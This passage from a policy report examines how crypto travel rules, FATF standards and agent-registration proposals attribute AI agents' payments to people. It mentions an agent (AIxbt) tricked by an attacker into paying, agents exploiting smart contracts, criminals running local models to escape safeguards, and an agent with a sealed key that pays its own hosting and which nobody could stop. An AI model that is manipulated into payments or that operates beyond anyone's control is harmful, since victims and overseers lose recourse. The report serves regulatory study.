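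The third record may leave out both. Mara's side has no exchange to send a message, so Quay's exchange has to collect the sender's details itself. According to the regulation's preamble, it is expected to get them from Quay. Quay may have Mara's real name, or the agent may have signed up with Delta's name or an invented one. Quay's exchange does not in principle have to verify the details, but it must check more closely if it learns that they are wrong or sees a suspicious pattern. If Quay also used a self-hosted wallet, the rule would produce no record.

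In all three cases, the record would be the same if Mara or an employee of Delta had entered the payment by hand. This is because an account holder who gives software permission to pay has arguably allowed every payment it makes, and so meets the definition of originator regardless of how the payment was chosen. An exchange's own logs may show that an order came through an API key rather than its phone app. That would distinguish programs from people but not AI agents from simple scripts, and the exchange does not have to pass this information on.

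The European Union requires the same data for transfers of any size. It first considered lighter duties for transfers of up to 1,000 euros, but legislators rejected the idea. According to the regulation's preamble, criminals can break a large sum into small ones, spread them over many addresses and use "automated processes" to do it. An agent could do all of this for little money. But the rule also covers harmless purchases, so a European exchange that carried out an x402 payment of a few cents for a customer would have to collect the same data as for Mara's 5,000 units.

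### Proving control of a self-hosted wallet

When a customer sends more than 1,000 euros to a self-hosted address, or receives more than that from one, European law also requires the exchange to take "adequate measures" to assess whether the customer owns or controls the address.

The check establishes whether people are moving their own money, so it is less helpful for payments between strangers. When Quay receives the 5,000 units from a self-hosted wallet, its exchange must assess whether address A belongs to Quay. The address belongs to someone else, and the regulation does not automatically require the exchange to verify who that is.

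The check can reveal more at an earlier stage, when Mara gives the agent money to work with. Suppose she moves 5,000 units from her own exchange account to the self-hosted wallet that the agent uses. Her exchange now has to assess whether that wallet is hers. Pocher describes three methods that the industry uses:

- The customer sends a screenshot of the wallet showing the address.
- The customer makes a tiny payment from the address to the exchange, known as a Satoshi test after Bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor.
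- The customer signs a message with the address's private key.

The European Banking Authority, the EU agency that writes guidelines on the regulation, accepts both test payments and signed messages. A screenshot is the weakest evidence, because anyone can edit a picture and many wallet programs display an address without having its key. A signed message is much stronger evidence if the exchange writes a new text each time, because a valid signature then shows that the signer had access to the key after the exchange issued the text.

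An AI agent with access to the key can produce that signature in a moment. How misleading the result is depends on where the agent got its signing power. If Mara holds the master key and the agent has a temporary one, the exchange will correctly conclude that the wallet is Mara's. If the wallet is Delta's, the agent could sign the text that Mara forwards, and the exchange would wrongly record the wallet as hers. Delta's agent could do this for every customer. An exchange might notice if a thousand of its customers claimed the same address, but if each customer used a different exchange, none of the exchanges would have reason to notice.

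A key sealed in a trusted execution environment is a harder case because the message is genuine but no human can sign it. Mara may still own the money, and if she can order the agent to return it, she can fairly claim to control the wallet too. The exchange's file could therefore be legally correct without showing that software makes all the payments.

Test payments have an extra weakness when the wallet is a smart account. An agent whose temporary key can spend up to 500 dollars a day can send the exchange a few cents. This proves it can make a small payment, but not that it, or the customer it acts for, can move the rest of the balance.

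Asking for both a signed message and a test payment adds little if the same key produces both. A live video call in which Mara opens the wallet would be better evidence that she has access, but it could not show that nobody else does. Each of these proofs also applies only to the day of the test, because Mara could hand over the key the next morning. Much of this was true before agents existed, since a friend or an accomplice can also sign a message, but agents make such help easier to get and available at any hour.

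The check is still useful because it creates a link that beneficial-ownership registers lack. An exchange that has tested Mara's claim to address A has a file connecting the address to a person whose identity it has verified. Even if the claim was false, the police would know whom to question.

Stricter rules would have drawbacks. Pocher warns that exchanges may refuse all dealings with self-hosted wallets because they seem risky, and that restrictions could drive activity to places that nobody supervises. Privacy campaigners fear total surveillance. The regulation gave the European Commission until 1 July 2026 to assess whether the methods of checking ownership work and whether to further restrict transfers involving these wallets. The United States has withdrawn a wallet proposal of its own.

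### The 2025 revision of Recommendation 16

FATF's original text on wire transfers focused on payments that start at the bank holding the customer's account. Many payments now start in an app or with a payment processor, so that bank may see only part of the payment chain. In June 2025 FATF revised the recommendation to settle who must supply the information. Under FATF (2025), the chain starts with the financial institution that receives the customer's instruction and ends with the one that services the recipient's account or pays out the cash.

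For cross-border payments between individuals above 1,000 dollars or euros, the standard information is name, address and date of birth. Under FATF's draft guidance, the first institution must verify all three for the sender, along with the account number. For the recipient, a country and town are enough as an address, and no date of birth is required. The recipient's institution must check whether the payment is going to the person the sender intended, which should catch some frauds. If the first institution does not hold the customer's money, it must also identify the account and institution the money comes from.

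The new starting point could change the first of Mara's three records. If Delta merely supplies software that passes instructions to an exchange, the exchange is the first institution in the chain, and it names its account holder, Delta. But if Delta's business amounts to transferring money for other people, Delta may count as a financial institution. The chain would then start when Mara instructed Delta, and Delta would have to name her as the originator. Under the draft guidance, countries should decide such questions by what a firm does, whatever it calls itself.

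Either way, the chain begins only when an instruction reaches an institution. Mara's agent might pass the job to a second agent, which might consult a third before contacting the exchange. The exchange would receive one instruction for one customer's account, and the travel rule would not require a record of the earlier steps.

FATF expects these changes to be fully implemented by the end of 2030. The guidance, which will not be binding, was still a draft when comments closed on 21 August 2026. In the accompanying memorandum, FATF (2026) asked firms how feasible it was to verify a sender's address from independent sources, which suggests that even this basic field is hard to get right. It also asked about payment systems that store personal details centrally and send only a reference number along the payment chain. The ABA Banking Journal, an American banking industry publication, expects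 the revision to affect the United States' own travel rule.

### Adoption and enforcement

Most countries that allow crypto businesses now have a travel rule for them, but fewer have enforced it. In a survey for its July 2026 progress report, FATF (2026) found that 91 of 109 jurisdictions, or 83 per cent, had passed the necessary legislation. Another 11 were working on it. But 55 of the 91 had not yet issued findings or directives, or taken any other supervisory or enforcement action, over VASPs' compliance with the rule.

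FATF (2026) announced the 83 per cent as a rise from 73 per cent a year earlier. Part of the rise comes from a change in which jurisdictions answered. The number with legislation rose by only six, from 85 to 91, while the total used in the calculation fell from 117 to 109. If the total had stayed at 117, the new share would have been 78 per cent.

The survey answers also come from the governments themselves, and nobody has independently verified them. Of the 205 jurisdictions in FATF's network, 58 did not answer, and FATF assumes that they have made no progress. Outside assessments are less favourable. By April 2026 assessors had rated 149 jurisdictions on the preventive duties they impose on VASPs, and only 43 met or mostly met the standard. Those duties include more than the travel rule, and some of the ratings may be out of date, so the figure does not show that the other countries' travel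 rules are defective, though it does suggest that passing a law is the easier part of meeting the standard.

FATF offers some innocent explanations for the lack of enforcement. Many of the laws are new, and supervisors may be helping firms correct their mistakes or may still have open cases. A count of countries also gives a tiny market the same weight as a large one, although the jurisdictions that FATF classes as having important VASP activity account for about 97 per cent of the global market. None of the figures measures how often a travel-rule message contains the right name.

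### Exchanges that cannot or will not answer

Uneven adoption causes trouble even for exchanges that follow the rule. An exchange in a country with a travel rule must send its customer's details to the recipient's exchange, but if the other country has no such rule, the recipient's exchange may have no system for receiving them and no duty to reply. The industry calls this the sunrise issue, because the rule comes into force at different times in different places. The first exchange must either lose the business or make the transfer without knowing whether the recipient's exchange will use or protect the data. Under the European Union regulation, exchanges should also assess whether a foreign recipient can protect personal data to European standards, which may give them another reason to refuse.

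The American travel rule still has a threshold of 3,000 dollars, whereas the European rule has none. If an American exchange sends 2,000 dollars' worth of stablecoins to a European one, it may have no duty at home to include the sender's details, but the European exchange must obtain them or decline the transfer.

The sending exchange first has to find out whom to contact. A blockchain address does not show whether it belongs to a self-hosted wallet or an exchange, or which exchange. The customer may provide this information, and analysis firms sell lists of addresses they have linked to known services. But a customer who wants to avoid a message between exchanges can describe the recipient's address as self-hosted. FATF reports that countries, too, still struggle to identify who is running a VASP business, and that only 76 of 130 jurisdictions have licensed or registered one.

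Some exchanges take advantage of this. FATF describes offshore VASPs that seek customers in countries where they have no licence and advise those customers to hide their location or give false information. Some open accounts at licensed exchanges, posing as ordinary retail customers, and pass their own customers' trades through them. The licensed exchange will send a complete travel-rule message for each transfer, but the verified name in it will be that of the person or company fronting the account. If Delta used such an offshore exchange, Quay's exchange would learn neither Mara's name nor Delta's, even though the message would look complete.

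## The view that existing rules already reach the deployer

One view of AI agents' payments holds that anti-money-laundering law already places duties on people who run agents for others, and that authorities should enforce those duties before creating a legal category for agents. On this view, names usually go missing because a firm evades its duties, as when an offshore exchange hides its customers behind an account at a licensed one.

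### Duties for persons, whatever the tool

In this view, an AI agent is a tool. It cannot hold a licence, pay a fine or answer police questions, so any duty has to fall on a person or company, which the law identifies by the service it provides. FATF calls its standards technology-neutral, meaning that the same service carries the same duties whatever technology delivers it. For example, a crypto cash machine can sell bitcoin for banknotes without an employee, but its operator may still be a VASP according to FATF's *Updated Guidance* (2021), which explains how the standards apply to crypto-assets.

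A separate category for agents could weaken the law. Firms would argue about whether their software was autonomous enough to qualify, and a firm whose software qualified might escape its ordinary duties. The existing approach avoids that dispute because FATF holds that automating a service "does not relieve the controlling party of obligations".

Lawyers already give their clients similar advice. Klungness and Rosenthal, in *The Rise (and Risks) of AI Agents in Crypto*, tell companies whose agents help provide financial services to check their duties under existing law. For example, using software to raise money from American investors under an investment contract is likely to count as a securities offering.

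If this view is right, existing rules would help with attribution. As a VASP, Delta would have to identify Mara, keep records of her payments and send her name with her transfers. These are the records that an investigator starting from address A lacks, and the blockchain would still not reveal them.

### When a deployer is a VASP

FATF defines a VASP as a person or company that carries out at least one of five activities as a business, for or on behalf of someone else:

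- exchanging crypto-assets for ordinary money
- exchanging one crypto-asset for another
- transferring crypto-assets
- safeguarding or administering them, or the means of controlling them
- providing financial services connected with an issuer's sale of them

Software can't meet this definition because it is neither a person nor a company. But the people who own or operate it may, if they use it to provide or "actively facilitate" one of these services.

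A hobbyist who runs an agent at home with personal savings is not a VASP, however often the agent trades, because the definition requires a customer and the agent trades only for its owner. The same is true of a company whose agent trades only the company's own money. A business also does not become a VASP by accepting crypto-assets as payment, so a deployer whose agent sells weather data for stablecoins takes on no duties by doing so. FATF also excludes people who perform a service very infrequently and for non-commercial reasons, such as a friend who once lets Mara use a home-made agent for free. The existing rules help attribute transactions to all these deployers only indirectly, through an exchange that has identified them as customers.

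Delta is in a different position because the money is Mara's. Delta regularly exchanges and transfers customers' savings through its agent and charges a fee. If it holds the keys, it is also safeguarding the savings. FATF's examples of services that can qualify include platforms for algorithm-based trading, which is close to what Delta offers. So Delta is probably a VASP, although that depends on national law, for which FATF sets only a minimum.

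The answer is less obvious if Mara keeps the master key to a smart account and gives Delta's agent a temporary key that can spend 500 dollars a day. FATF defines control as the ability to hold, trade, transfer or spend a crypto-asset, and it doesn't require that ability to be exclusive. It also expects countries to cover businesses that can move a customer's assets but are supposed to do so only on the customer's instructions. On this reading, Delta would still be a VASP, at least for the sums the temporary key can move.

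Delta could instead sell Mara a program that she runs on her own computer with her own keys. FATF says someone who solely creates or sells software may not be a VASP. A service whose agent prepares each transaction for Mara to sign falls between these two cases. A customer with sole control throughout may not be receiving a transfer service, but the provider could still qualify as a VASP by actively facilitating the transfer. FATF explains that phrase only as active involvement in providing the service, so two national authorities could reasonably disagree about such a product.

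Whether a signing service is a VASP depends on what it controls. A company that holds the whole key for its customers normally is one, while a company that only makes wallet software or rents out computing power is not. Services that split a key into shares are harder to classify. FATF says a company is not exempt merely because a transaction also needs other people's keys, and that the extent of its influence matters. A service that can refuse a payment but cannot make one alone has some influence, though less than Delta has.

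When a service keeps the key in a trusted execution environment, its operator arguably still has control if it can replace the software that uses the key, even if it can't read the key itself. An operator that can do neither looks more like a cloud company, which FATF treats as an ancillary supplier. The firms that develop and host the AI model would probably also fall outside the definition, because they supply software and computing power and never handle the money.

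A deployer might also start a service, seal its key and abandon it. FATF says that launching such a service creates duties even if everything afterwards is automatic, especially if the person who launched it keeps an administrative key or continues to collect fees. That person should assess the money-laundering risk before launch. Planning to abandon the agent is therefore a poor legal defence, but there may be nobody left to check the identity of customers who arrive later.

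### Finding who controls a DeFi service

Delta is a named company, but many services on public blockchains have no obvious operator, because smart contracts (programs stored and run on the blockchain) do the lending or trading. FATF's *Targeted Report on Regulatory Challenges from Decentralised Finance (DeFi)* (July 2026) gives non-binding guidance on finding the people behind such services. It sorts arrangements by whether anyone has control or sufficient influence over the arrangement as a whole.

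| Who is in control? | Do FATF's standards apply? | What should supervisors do? |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody whom authorities can identify | Yes | License or register the controller, and supervise the service |
| Somebody whom authorities cannot readily identify | Yes | Search by all reasonable means; if that fails, manage the risk as if nobody were in control, but keep looking |
| Nobody: the arrangement is "truly decentralised" | No | Manage the risk through connected firms, such as exchanges, stablecoin issuers and the operators of websites that give access to the service |

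The middle row poses a difficulty for the view that existing rules are enough. An anonymous controller has the same duties as a known one, but FATF accepts that authorities may have to treat the service as unregulated for practical purposes. It expects them first to study voting records and the behaviour of connected wallets, consult police and foreign authorities, and ask the service who runs it.

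FATF understands control as the ability to take key decisions. A controller is someone who can in practice determine or materially influence important operations or the delivery of services, "and/or" someone who derives significant economic benefit from them. Read literally, the "and/or" means that a large enough benefit could suffice without any power to decide. However, FATF excludes broadly distributed returns to token holders who have no control or influence. A thousand token holders who only gain when the price rises are therefore not controllers, but a person whose address collects the service's fees may be.

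The guidance lists signs of control that investigators can look for on the blockchain. Somebody may be able to:

- replace the contracts' code or switch them off
- set fees, rewards or risk limits without anyone else's agreement
- choose or override the source of price data
- hold the keys to core contracts on which the rest depend
- receive fees or other income from the service
- decide who may use it
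- command enough votes to settle its decisions

These signs need interpretation. An emergency switch that its holders have disclosed may or may not amount to control, whereas a secret back door often does. Votes are also easy to misread. In a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), holders of a special token vote on changes to the service. FATF warns that founders sometimes hand a service to a DAO in name only and retain enough tokens to keep running it. Fewer than 1 per cent of wallets may hold a majority of the votes, and one person may own several wallets that appear unconnected.

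Other signs, off the blockchain, include acting as a signatory for the service's funds, running its website or app, and employing its main contributors. Setting the development plan, managing essential servers and controlling the official branding may also indicate influence. FATF distinguishes people with such powers from individual developers who contribute code without real control.

FATF does not weight the indicators and tells countries to apply them flexibly. This suits services that differ widely, but it also means a founder could count as a controller in one country and an ordinary contributor in another.

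### Applying the indicators to an agent

FATF wrote the indicators for DeFi, but extending them to agents is fairly natural, because in both cases people keep some power over software that handles money by itself. The 2021 guidance also lists similar questions for any service whose status is unclear, including who profits from it, who can change its rules, who holds the data on its operations and who could shut it down.

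| Power | Sign of control in DeFi | Counterpart in Mara's case |
|---|---|---|
| Upgrade | Replacing a contract's code | Delta changes the agent's instructions, tools or AI model |
| Pause | Switching a contract off | Delta stops the agent, or Mara cancels its temporary key |
| Fund | Managing the service's treasury | Mara supplies the savings, and Delta pays for the servers |
| Set limits | Setting risk limits | Mara sets a daily spending cap, and Delta lists the permitted tokens |
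| Choose information | Selecting the source of price data | Delta selects the data services that the agent consults |
| Collect fees | Receiving the service's income | Delta takes its fee |
| Provide access | Running the website or app | Delta runs the app in which Mara gives her instructions |

Delta has some power in every row. Mara also has three of the powers, and would have nearly all of them if she ran the agent herself, but that would not make her a VASP. The control test only identifies the person behind a service. To be a VASP, that person must also provide the service to others as a business. FATF adds that several people can control different parts of one arrangement, and that this does not reduce anyone's duties.

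The company that developed the AI model is harder to treat as the controller of Delta's business. An update to the model may change the behaviour of thousands of agents at once, much like an upgrade to a contract. But the developer does not decide which agents use the new version for which customers, and it has no share in their fees. Calling it the controller would be as odd as calling the maker of a spreadsheet program the controller of a bank.

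The comparison with DeFi is weakest on evidence. Anyone who can read a smart contract's code can usually see which address can upgrade it. An agent's instructions, tools and model, however, sit on private servers, and Delta can change them without leaving a trace on the blockchain. A supervisor could still follow fees and payments on the ledger, but would need Delta's cooperation or a court order to check most of the items in the table.

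An agent might also have no controller. Its key could be sealed in a processor, with no way to change its software and no fees going to anyone. Somebody normally pays for the agent's computers and can stop it by no longer paying. If the agent paid its own hosting bills from its earnings, nobody could stop it that way, and it would resemble FATF's truly decentralised arrangement.

### The Ooki DAO judgment

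FATF illustrates its control test with an American case. From 2019 a company called bZeroX ran a program on Ethereum that let users bet on the prices of crypto-assets with borrowed money. The company held administrator keys that allowed it to update the code, suspend trading and direct where funds went. In August 2021 it transferred control to a DAO, later renamed Ooki DAO. The program kept working the same way and collecting fees from users.

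The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives markets, sued the DAO in 2022. It alleged that the founders had expected the transfer to put the program beyond regulators' reach. The statute applies to any "person", which it defines to include associations. Judge William Orrick of the US District Court for the Northern District of California found in his *Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment* (2023) that the DAO was an unincorporated association and so could be liable as a person. *From Code to Consequence*, by the law firm Proskauer, describes an earlier ruling on the same point as pivotal to the litigation.

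*Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2023) ordered the DAO to pay $643,542 and take down its website. It also required American web-hosting companies that received notice of the order to remove the pages. The CFTC (2023) reported that its separate administrative order had found the founders liable, both for controlling the original company and as members of the DAO, even though they had transferred the keys to a group of token holders.

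The judgment helps this view but is not a strong precedent. Nobody appeared for the DAO, so the judge accepted the CFTC's properly pleaded facts as true. Jason Civalleri, a lawyer quoted in Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case*, explains that anyone who appeared might have been treated as a member and become personally liable. Four outside groups did file arguments disputing that the DAO was legally an association. The case also concerned commodities law, and the judge did not apply FATF's test of control or sufficient influence.

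A later criminal case is firmer evidence that authorities can reach the people behind code. FATF's DeFi report describes Samourai Wallet, a service that mixed customers' crypto-assets to hide their origin and handled more than $237 million in illegal transactions. Its two founders, who had promoted it to criminals, received prison sentences of five and four years in November 2025. Police in Iceland obtained critical transaction data from the service's server there. Like an investigation of Delta, this case depended on private records as well as the public ledger.

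### What regulators have said about agents

Official statements about AI mostly concern crime or the conduct of licensed firms. The passage on AI in FATF's progress report of 16 July (FATF, 2026) deals mainly with its use by criminals. FATF describes fraudsters who stole more than 1 million dollars by posing as recruiters, using invented profiles and deepfake video interviews, and persuading victims to install malware or give access to their wallets. FATF also warns that agents may search smart contracts for weaknesses and write code to exploit them, and that criminals can avoid the safeguards of commercial services by running freely available models on their own machines. It recommends better controls against deepfakes and more use of AI by investigators. The passage does not discuss agents that pay bills or open accounts for honest users.

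The preamble to the European Union's travel-rule regulation has a similar emphasis, but the regulation defines an originator broadly enough to cover an account holder who lets software make payments.

Dubai's Virtual Assets Regulatory Authority (VARA) applies its *Technology and Information Rulebook* to every VASP it licenses. VARA's general counsel, Ruben Bombardi, says in Emirates 24/7's *Crypto regulation* that a VASP using algorithms or AI in its activities must have appropriate governance, testing and audits. This puts the duty on the firm, as one would expect under this view, but the duty concerns how well the firm manages its software, not whose instructions the software is following.

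In FATF's report, the closest statements about the United States, Singapore and Hong Kong concern DeFi. In a 2023 risk assessment, the US Treasury looked for the actors who control or provide DeFi services. It separated the legal question of whether existing rules cover those actors from the practical difficulty of supervising them. Singapore's central bank expects licensed crypto firms to consider a customer's DeFi activities when they assess that customer's risk. A firm that offers services through a DeFi platform must also examine the platform's controls against money laundering. Hong Kong's police monitor the governance and revenue sources of widely used DeFi services. An exchange in Singapore or Hong Kong could apply the same approach to a customer who uses an AI agent, but these measures do not specify how.

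All these authorities address people and firms, and none of the statements gives software duties of its own. Supporters of the view can cite this, but it is weak evidence that the existing rules are sufficient for agents, because a regulator that had not yet considered agents could have written the same texts as one that had decided the rules cover them.

### Who runs a service and who caused a payment

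The main objection is that the control test identifies the person who runs a service, while attribution requires knowing who was behind a particular transaction. If Delta has a thousand customers, the finding that it controls its agents applies equally to every payment they make, so it does not show which payment was Mara's or why the agent chose address B.

Supporters have a good reply to the first part of this objection. Once Delta is a VASP, it must know its customers and keep records of their transactions, so it should be able to connect Mara to the 5,000 units. An example FATF reports from Bermuda suggests this is workable even for a service that doesn't hold customers' money. The trading service DerivaDex sought a licence there and operates under supervision with up to 1,000 active users. It pays an outside company to check users' identity documents, compare their faces with the documents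 and monitor the users for signs of money laundering.

The reply is less convincing about the choice of address B. Lawmakers designed these duties around customer files and payment records. A supervisor might persuade Delta to keep the agent's instructions, the model's output and the pages the agent read, but the ordinary duties probably do not require all of this. Without such logs, Delta's file would show that the payment came from Mara's savings, but not how the agent came to make it.

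The reply also depends on Delta having done its duty before the investigation began. One of Ooki DAO's violations was that it had no programme for identifying its customers. The court could penalise the organisation and order its website offline, but it could not obtain traders' names that nobody had collected. Enforcement of this kind is still rare in DeFi. Only two of the 142 jurisdictions that answered FATF's survey have licensed or registered a DeFi service.

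A compliant operator may still be the wrong person to blame for a payment. In the AIxbt case, the control test would identify whoever ran the agent, not the attacker who tricked it.

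## The view that agents should be registered to an owner

If regulators enforced existing law against Delta, an investigator could read its customer files, but no official record would mention the agent. Several scholars and engineers want to create such a record. They would adapt company registers, customer checks and the travel rule to agents, so that anyone dealing with an agent can confirm that a real person or company is behind it, and the authorities can find out who. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) treats registering and identifying agents as legal infrastructure that AI needs alongside rules on what it may do.

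### Tying an agent's acts to a person

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a householder who lets an AI assistant improve a slow internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself and brings in agents built on other companies' models. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's access points. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the one that approved the connection. Somebody has to establish whose agent did what before a court can decide who is liable.

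The authors call the link between an AI's act and a human principal "thin identity" and compare it to the know-your-customer rules under which banks identify their customers. The link does not make the person liable, but it gives a victim or the police somebody to question. The authors expect even honest people to resist being linked to their agents, because anyone who uses an agent risks liability and would prefer its acts to be hard to trace. Hiding is also easy, since starting another copy of an agent takes far less effort than stealing an identity or forming a shell company.

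In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) use the term identity binding for authenticating a person or company and then linking that identity to an agent or its actions. They compare it to a licence plate, which lets the authorities find a car's keeper without displaying the keeper's name publicly. The identity can be linked to a single running copy of an agent, with its own history and tools, because copies of the same software may work for different users. The link can also include more than one party, such as an employee who uses an agent, the manager who reviews its work and the company that employs them.

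A bank or exchange already performs the first step for Mara's agent when it checks her passport. The second step is mostly missing. Chan and colleagues point out that many online services know their users only by a pseudonym, and that agents dealing with one another have no comparable way to verify who is behind them.

### The algorithmic corporation

Arbel and colleagues propose to link AI agents to their owners through a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp, which people would own and AI systems would run. Like any company, it could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Its founders would have to disclose its owners, and a change of owner would take effect only once it was on the public record, as with a sale of land.

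Each A-corp would have a master key, and the law would recognise an AI's act as the company's only if the act carried a digital certificate traceable to that key. The A-corp's managing agent could issue tokens with narrower powers to other agents. Suppose Delta formed an A-corp to invest for its customers. The managing agent might let a second agent research lenders and a third pay up to 5,000 units before Friday. The third would present its token to Quay Lending, which would check the signature and the limit against a national registry of A-corps and their public keys. An attempt to pay 6,000 would fail the check. The authors expect a check to take milliseconds, since browsers already verify websites in much the same way.

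An investigator could later trace the token to the master key, then use the registry to find the owners. This would be better evidence of execution than a company register or a travel-rule message because it shows which delegated authority the payment used, though it would not explain why the agent chose Quay.

The owner is also not always the user. If Delta owns the A-corp, a registry search leads to Anna and Priya, the people behind Delta, while Mara, the user, appears only in Delta's files. If Mara owned an A-corp herself, she would be on the registry, but Delta, which configured the agent, might not be.

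The law would treat everything done with a valid certificate as the A-corp's own act. An ordinary employer can sometimes argue that an employee acted outside the job, but an A-corp could not make that argument about an agent, because the agent would have no separate legal existence. This would make it easier to decide whom to sue. But if an attacker tricked the agent into paying, as happened to AIxbt, the certificate would identify the victim's company and not the attacker.

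The proposal is less clear about who may see the owners' names. It describes A-corps as publicly tying AI actions to known humans, but also says that a certificate need not reveal the person to a counterparty in ordinary dealings. It compares this to a card payment, in which the shop sees a valid card and the bank knows the cardholder. The card model would fit European law better, since the Court of Justice ruled in September against unconditional publication of shareholders' details.

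### Why its authors want more than thin identity

Finding the owner may achieve little, because owners can be abroad, bankrupt or dead. Even an owner who is easy to find may have had no practical way to prevent the harm, because watching every decision would defeat the purpose of using an agent. If Mara never saw the transfer to Quay, a penalty on her would not have stopped it. Arbel and colleagues compare this to a shop employee who commits a violent crime. The law may punish the employer for careless supervision, but it also needs to be able to punish the employee.

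They therefore also want thick identity, which means telling AI agents apart as units with stable goals, so that a penalty affects the agent that caused the harm. The A-corp is supposed to produce this without anyone looking inside the software. An agent needs money and computing power to pursue any goal, and the A-corp would hold both, so a court could take them away. The AI system in charge would then have a reason to share its powers only with systems that have the same goals, and A-corps that chose badly would run out of money.

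This is a prediction about how AI systems will respond to incentives, and no A-corp exists to test it on. One complication, acknowledged in a footnote to the paper, is that the human owner could take the company's assets out as dividends and wind it up, which would leave the AI with nothing to lose. But attribution in the sense used here needs only the link to people, which would work even if the prediction were wrong.

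### Limited liability in exchange for registration

People need a reason to register. Werbach (2026), in *Agents, Inc*, proposes a registry with three tiers. Basic registration gives an agent a unique identifier. Standard registration creates a legal object with defined attributes and brings legal protections, including limited liability, which is the incentive to register. Full registration requires a surety bond (a guarantee that pays out if the registrant does not) and a contract that sets out how to resolve disputes. Courts could remove limited liability by "piercing the veil", the existing practice of making a company's owners pay its debts when they have abused the company form. Werbach expects the registry to give insurers the information they need to cover agents, and expects demand for insurance to keep people registering without a government mandate.

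Arbel and colleagues would also give owners limited liability. Owners would lose at most what they had invested, unless they had left the A-corp without enough capital, mixed its money with their own, or used it for fraud. Owners who had personally ordered the wrongdoing would get no protection.

Delta can already get limited liability, however, by forming an ordinary limited liability company in Delaware. The certificate of formation need only give the address of the company's registered office and the name and address of its agent for legal papers. Since March 2025 the company has not had to report its owners to the federal government either. A registry that requires more information for the same protection will attract firms that want to look trustworthy or need insurance, but it will be of little use to fraudsters, who rely on not being found.

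The two proposals also differ over technology. Werbach would run the registry on a blockchain, but Arbel and colleagues consider blockchains a poor fit because blockchains were designed to work anonymously and without governments. An A-corp registry would therefore be an ordinary government database, and nothing on a blockchain would automatically refer to it.

### Know-your-agent checks, and names that accompany a payment

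A related idea is called "know your agent". A customer check identifies the customer, and an agent check would also establish what the agent may do and who authorized it. Gong combines know-your-agent checks with human escalation and the allocation of liability, and argues that a firm must also ask whether each important step stayed within the principal's mandate.

Companies that sell identity software to businesses already register their clients' agents, link each agent to a verified employee or organisation, and log its actions, according to *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026). Other frameworks give agents public identities and track records so that strangers can decide whether to trust them. A track record may deter bad behaviour but, as He and colleagues observe, it does not give a defrauded customer anyone to sue; for that, the agent must be linked to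 a legal person.

Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a more complete design from an August workshop. A third-party registry would verify Mara, then give her agent a pseudonymous identifier. Quay could ignore the identifier, confirm that it exists, or query a profile of the agent. The standard profile would list the AI models the agent uses, the tests they have undergone, the agent's provider and principal, and the limits of its authority. The registry could keep sensitive details with a neutral party and release them only through legal process. Industry could begin with existing standards, without a new law or government body.

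The identifier would work partly like the travel rule, because it accompanies the agent into a transaction and can be traced to a name. But the travel rule requires the sender's exchange to send the name itself, and requires the receiving exchange to act if the name is missing. In the workshop's design, the name stays at the registry, and Quay may choose not to ask for it.

A full travel rule for agents would require the paying agent to send the names of its deployer and user, or references to them, and the receiving agent to refuse payments without them. Payment software already has places where such data might go. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in commerce between agents, describes a protocol called AP2 in which agents exchange machine-readable statements of the payment they want before committing to it. Adding a name to such a statement is technically easy,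 but someone would still have to verify it, as exchanges do under the existing travel rule. As of early 2026, Mao and colleagues classed AP2 as a research proposal without a widely adopted implementation. They considered the Machine Payments Protocol, by the payments company Stripe and the blockchain Tempo, the most mature of the agent-payment protocols they examined.

### China's split-knowledge design

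The most developed system is Chinese. It divides the link between a person and an agent between two government bodies, so that neither can identify the person alone. The State Information Center, a public institution under the country's economic planning agency, knows the agent's key. The Ministry of Public Security knows the person. If Mara lived in China and ran her own agent, registration and tracing would work like this:

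1. Mara opens the Center's app, which sends her to the ministry's identity service. The service verifies who she is, including by a facial check.
2. The ministry sends the Center a confirmation and a reference number but no name. The number is always the same for Mara's dealings with the Center, and different for her dealings with any other organisation.
3. The Center issues Mara a digital identifier. She installs its connecting software on her own device and links her agent to the identifier.
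4. The agent keeps a private key of its own, and the Center records the matching public key. It then issues a credential stating that the agent has a verified principal. The credential contains neither Mara's name nor the reference number.
5. When the agent calls a service that demands accountability, it presents a fresh proof based on the credential. The service checks the proof and keeps it.
6. If something goes wrong, a legal authority takes the service's record and orders the Center to hand over the reference number for that agent. It then orders the ministry to match the number to a name.

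A company can also register agents, with a national database of organisations taking the ministry's place. This registration would identify Delta but not necessarily Anna and Priya, so an investigator might still need the beneficial-ownership rules.

He and colleagues list real advantages. The businesses that deal with the agent never learn Mara's name, so they cannot sell it or lose it in a data breach. A thief who broke into one of the two bodies would get only half of the link. An official needs two orders to identify somebody, and these leave two separate records.

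The paper also describes the system's weaknesses frankly. Both bodies belong to the same state, and only law and procedure, not technical controls, prevent an improper request. Neither body tells people that it has helped to identify them. No overseer can currently combine the two sets of records to look for abuse. A fraud victim can find out who ran an agent only by persuading the authorities to trace it. These admissions deserve some credit because the paper's writers are insiders, including the system's architect and staff of the institutions that operate it. For the same reason, nobody outside has been able to test the claims about how well it works.

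Their paper describes a system they had built and were testing internally, with a public launch planned for the third quarter of 2026. The paper gives no usage figures, and registration is voluntary under current Chinese law. The system registers the agent's own key, which need not be the key to a blockchain account. An investigator who starts with address A would need other evidence, such as a service's record of the agent's call, to link it to the registered agent.

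### Delaware's artificial intelligence company

Delaware, the legal home of more than 2 million companies, is considering something close to the A-corp. In July 2026 its Secretary of State and the founder of Norm Ai, which leads the project with the state, proposed the artificial intelligence company, or AIC, whose daily business an AI agent would manage. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC*, argue that giving an autonomous system a legal identity creates an entity that can be held responsible and made to pay damages. They warn that the activity will otherwise move offshore, beyond the reach of any court.

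AICs would exist only inside a 30-month trial that excludes banking. Each would have a single member, in effect a sole owner, who would have to keep it adequately funded. The member would be liable for the AIC's debts only after failing to fund it or using it for fraud or a wilful breach of law. Counterparties would learn that they were dealing with a temporary test company and how to complain about it.

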